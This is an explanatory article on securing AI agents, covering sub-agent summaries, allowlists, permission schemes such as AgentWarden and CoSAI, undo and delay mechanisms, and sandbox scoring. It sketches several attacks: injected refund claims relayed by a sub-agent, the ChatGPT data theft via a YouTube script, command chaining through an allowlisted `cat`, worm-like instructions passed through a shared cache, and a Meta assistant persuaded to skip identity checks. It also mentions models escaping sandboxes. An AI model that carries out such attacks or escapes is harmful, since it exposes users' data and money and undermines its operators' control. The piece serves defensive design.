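A summary can carry hostile instructions into the full handler even without any memory. Suppose the main assistant asks a sub-agent, a second agent that handles part of the job, to read the PDF. The sub-agent has no tools, but it can still repeat the PDF's claim that "head office has approved a full refund". The main assistant may well believe this claim from its own sub-agent, though it might have doubted it in a stranger's PDF. In Gros and Gleave's experiment, false claims often became more persuasive when they looked like tool results, which suggests that the danger is real.

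The orchestrating code should give a summary the same label as the document it came from. A sub-agent's authority also needs a limit. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, argues that it should never exceed the parent agent's, and that a handover should fail if the next system in the chain can't enforce a restriction.

### What an allowlisted service grants

A developer who adds a website to an allowlist usually has one use in mind, but the allowlist permits every function the site offers. For example, Anthropic's Cowork needed to reach Anthropic's servers, and an attacker could use the same permission to upload a user's files to the attacker's account.

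An attack on ChatGPT worked in a similar way. According to Willison, OpenAI let ChatGPT's web page load scripts from only a few domains, including YouTube. Researchers at Parameter Labs found a YouTube service that returned code they supplied, so the browser ran their code as an approved script. This was the last step in a longer attack that let them create a ChatGPT link that could steal the private data of any signed-in user who opened it. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

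Command allowlists have the same weakness. Snowflake's Cortex agent treated `cat`, a command that displays files, as safe to run without asking. The company PromptArmor showed that a `cat` command could contain a second command that downloaded and ran an attacker's program.

These attacks used functions that the services and commands already had. An attacker may also find a flaw in a service and take it over. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that the attacker can then reach everything the service can. For example, a package server on the shop's allowlist might have unrestricted internet access.

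The shop should therefore give the model access to specific functions instead of whole websites. Its courier's website may let a caller track a parcel, redirect it or read the delivery address. A small tool could accept one of this customer's order numbers, look up the tracking number and return only the delivery date. The model could then do nothing else with the courier, even if the tool's credential permitted more.

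Agents in separate sandboxes can also influence each other through a shared service. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes isolated agents that changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green argues that email, Slack or shared documents could carry instructions between personal assistants in the same way. A hostile instruction could then spread like a worm, with each agent passing it to the next. The shop can prevent this by making shared services read-only from inside the sandbox.

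Developers also have to consider the messages that a sandboxed model sends on purpose. For example, a shop's model that can email anyone could send every customer a fake bill from the shop's real address. The shop's code should look up the recipient and fill in a template that staff have written. If another agent will read the message, the code should send only typed fields.

### Who should set the permissions?

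Engineers disagree about how to set an agent's permissions. Some think a person should fix them in advance, others think a system should learn them for each kind of task, and others think whether an action is allowed should depend on who is asking and what the action affects.

Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing applications, favours existing fixed rules for agents that a company builds for a specific job. These agents' tools are ordinary web services, so the company can secure them like any other service. Octopus argues that the word "sandbox" means very little in that setting. The argument is persuasive for the refund tool. But Octopus leaves deception aside because it assumes that people don't usually read what such agents write, whereas the shop's customers do read it.

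The safety of fixed rules also depends on how well people write them. *SPA* (2026) notes that separate policies for each tool, like CaMeL's, can express detailed requirements, but the system's security then depends on every policy being correct and complete. That is probably manageable for a shop with five tools, but may not be for a general-purpose agent with hundreds.

Sidik and Rokach's AgentWarden tries to learn which permissions an agent needs, so that an agent asked only to summarise a document doesn't also get tools that run commands. It uses the user's first message to sort a session into one of six task types, then offers the tools for that type. Sessions it can't classify, about 12% of the total, get only tools for reading and searching. A separate filter checks each tool call.

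The evaluation used 500 generated tasks, 400 harmless and 100 hostile. The filter blocked 38 of the hostile tasks, the model refused 54, and the other eight led to no dangerous tool call. The model's own refusals accounted for more than half of this result. The filter blocked all 70 attempts to run commands because a fixed rule always blocks that tool. It also wrongly blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files.

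AgentWarden did much worse in a larger test of 949 injection cases from AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without it and 88.9% of the time with it. Sidik and Rokach explain that the hostile text arrived in tool results, while their system governs tool calls. Another reason may be that many of these attacks misuse a tool that the task needs, such as one that sends a payment. The system did little harm to ordinary work. When there was no attack, the agent completed 89.7% of tasks with AgentWarden and 90.7% without it.

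The learned part didn't work in practice. Both trained versions ended up offering a single tool, memory search, for every type of task, and AgentWarden went back to handwritten rules. The versions were trained in a simulation that penalised unused tools, which favoured offering almost none. The paper's figures for how many unnecessary tools the system removed also conflict. Better training data might fix the tool selection, but an attacker at a public support desk could still choose his own task type by writing the first message.

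CoSAI would tie each action to a principal (the person or system the agent acts for), a resource and a condition. In its main example, an agent trying to book a gym class for its user cancelled a stranger's reservation. The booking service let the agent call the cancellation function but never checked whose reservation it was cancelling. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the agent was using access it legitimately had.

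Meta's support assistant had a similar weakness. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that attackers got it to change the contact emails and passwords of well-known accounts by asking. When it requested a confirmation code, they persuaded it to continue without one. Meta had given the assistant authority over other people's accounts and, according to the report, had let the model decide whether someone had proved their identity, which ordinary code should have decided.

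In the shop, an authorisation of the kind CoSAI proposes might allow the logged-in customer a refund of up to £50 on order 204518, paid to the original card. This is Hardy's capability with a spending limit added. The payment service would check all these conditions on every call.

This is the best of the three approaches for a support desk, though someone still has to write the £50 rule in advance. Staff can set the conditions, and the login can identify the customer and her orders. A learned system could still help by removing tools that a request doesn't need, as long as it can never add any.

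### Rehearsing, delaying and undoing

Even a correct authorisation doesn't show that a refund is deserved. If the shop could reverse a bad refund, it could approve refunds more readily.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. The application can always restore the agent's knowledge by deleting the latest part of its context. An action $a$ in the world is reversible only if some other action $a^{-1}$ restores the earlier state:

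$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id}.$$

Here $\mathrm{id}$ means no overall change. Looking up an order changes nothing, so there is nothing to reverse. But if the reply contained someone else's address, the attacker still has it after the model's context is gone, so security decisions should treat disclosure as irreversible. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on timing. For example, the shop can change a delivery address back only before the van leaves.

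Undo has to be part of a tool from the beginning. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool has three parts. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves a copy of the database's structure and contents, then deletes the database, and keeps a script that can restore it from the copy. Nobody could write that script afterwards, because the deletion destroys the information it needs. CoAgent marks external email and payments as unrecoverable because no script can reverse them.

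Many actions can be undone only partly or for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services state their terms for undoing each request, such as a deadline, or a rule that the customer can cancel the service but not recover the fee. If one request relies on several services, the earliest deadline applies. For example, if a shop can cancel a warehouse order within two hours and the courier within 30 minutes, it would have 30 minutes to reverse both.

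When an action can't be truly reversed, a company can only compensate for it. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM plans compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order if a task fails. But a language model generates these steps, and compensation may depend on someone else's cooperation, which is unlikely if, for example, a thief has received a refund.

Delay is more reliable for payments. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's external effects until the whole task passes a check. In its notation,

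$$\mathrm{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \mathrm{valid}(T, C_t) \land \mathrm{staged}(E) \land \mathrm{recoverable}(W, D).$$

Cordon can commit a task only if the task is valid under the current constraints, its external effects are still on hold, and the local state can be restored. The constraints cover what the user wants, what the agent is authorized to do, and what the policy allows. Once an email or payment has gone out, Cordon can only record it or arrange compensation.

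The delay is useful only if the check adds something new. The shop gains nothing if the same hijacked model reviews its own refund an hour later. An employee who looks at a photograph of the door, however, has evidence that the model didn't have.

A third option is to give the model simulated tools. POLAR mentions ToolEmu, which emulates tool calls so that developers can test an agent before releasing it. A fake refund tool would show, at no risk, whether the white paragraph gets the model to request a refund. Simulated tools are less suitable for live requests, because an honest customer needs a real refund, and telling her that a simulated one had gone through would be a lie. An attacker could also behave well in the simulation, as malware does on a test machine.

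The shop should use simulation before launch and undo for changes such as a delivery date. Suspicious refunds should wait for an employee.

### How can anyone measure a sandbox?

All these permissions are safe only if the sandbox enforces them. In 2026, capable models left environments that their developers had thought were isolated, so calling an environment a sandbox is poor evidence that it is isolated.

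The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, an open scoring scheme published in March 2026, is meant to replace the word "sandbox" with numerical scores. It rates the strength of seven layers separately, each from 0 to 4: isolation of the computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. The scale for the network layer is shown below.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
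|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Open internet access |
| 1 | The program can ignore the rule | A proxy setting that the program may skip |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the rule | A proxy that receives all the traffic |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the rule | A network filter in the operating system |
| 4 | The resource doesn't exist inside | No network connection at all |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an operator can set the rules. Separate scores can expose a weakness that a single overall grade would hide. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, gives the cloud service E2B a strength of 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials, because code inside the sandbox can read any secret the developer passes in. The taxonomy's announcement describes a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials as the most common setup, and says it gives a false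 sense of security.

The scheme also uses these scores to rate protection against seven threats. It counts data theft as "addressed" when files, network and credentials all score at least 2. That rule doesn't fit a support assistant well, because a handler could score 4 on all three and still include another customer's address in its reply if the application had put that address in its context. The threshold also treats a proxy, which may have flaws, the same as having no network access.

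The scheme scores a combination of two products by taking the higher score at each layer. This is a reasonable way to find gaps, but it assumes that the products don't interfere with each other. For example, a sandbox that scored 4 for having no network can't keep that score when combined with a credential tool that needs a network connection.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, welcomes the scheme but notes that nearly all of the scores for the 26 products were inferred from documentation. The scheme also doesn't cover what happens after a sandbox fails, such as shutting down the agent or replacing stolen credentials. It scores log quality, but not how quickly a person learns that something is wrong.

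The scheme includes a program that can replace some of the inferred scores. Developers run it inside a sandbox, where it tries actions such as opening protected files and connecting to outside addresses. It can wrongly report no isolation in some virtual machines, and it can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox. If it finds no credentials, it gives no credential score, because they could be either well protected or absent. It makes only safe, standard attempts, so a good result shows that the settings work, but not that the sandbox would withstand a skilled attacker.

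Attacking the sandbox gives stronger evidence. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether models can break out of a container inside a hardened virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded from attacks by GPT 5.6-Cyber that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain a model with strong hacking skills. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better model or more time might change the result.

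The shop could test its refund rules with a short script instead of a model that can hack virtual machines. The script would make the worst call each permission allows, as CELLMATE did with GitLab. It would ask for a stranger's order, request £600 for a £90 table, save a note for the full handler, and send an email to an outside address. Every call should fail and alert someone. CoSAI recommends testing security controls before every run, much as programmers test their code. The script can try only the calls its author thought of, so the shop should add to it whenever it gives the assistant a new tool.
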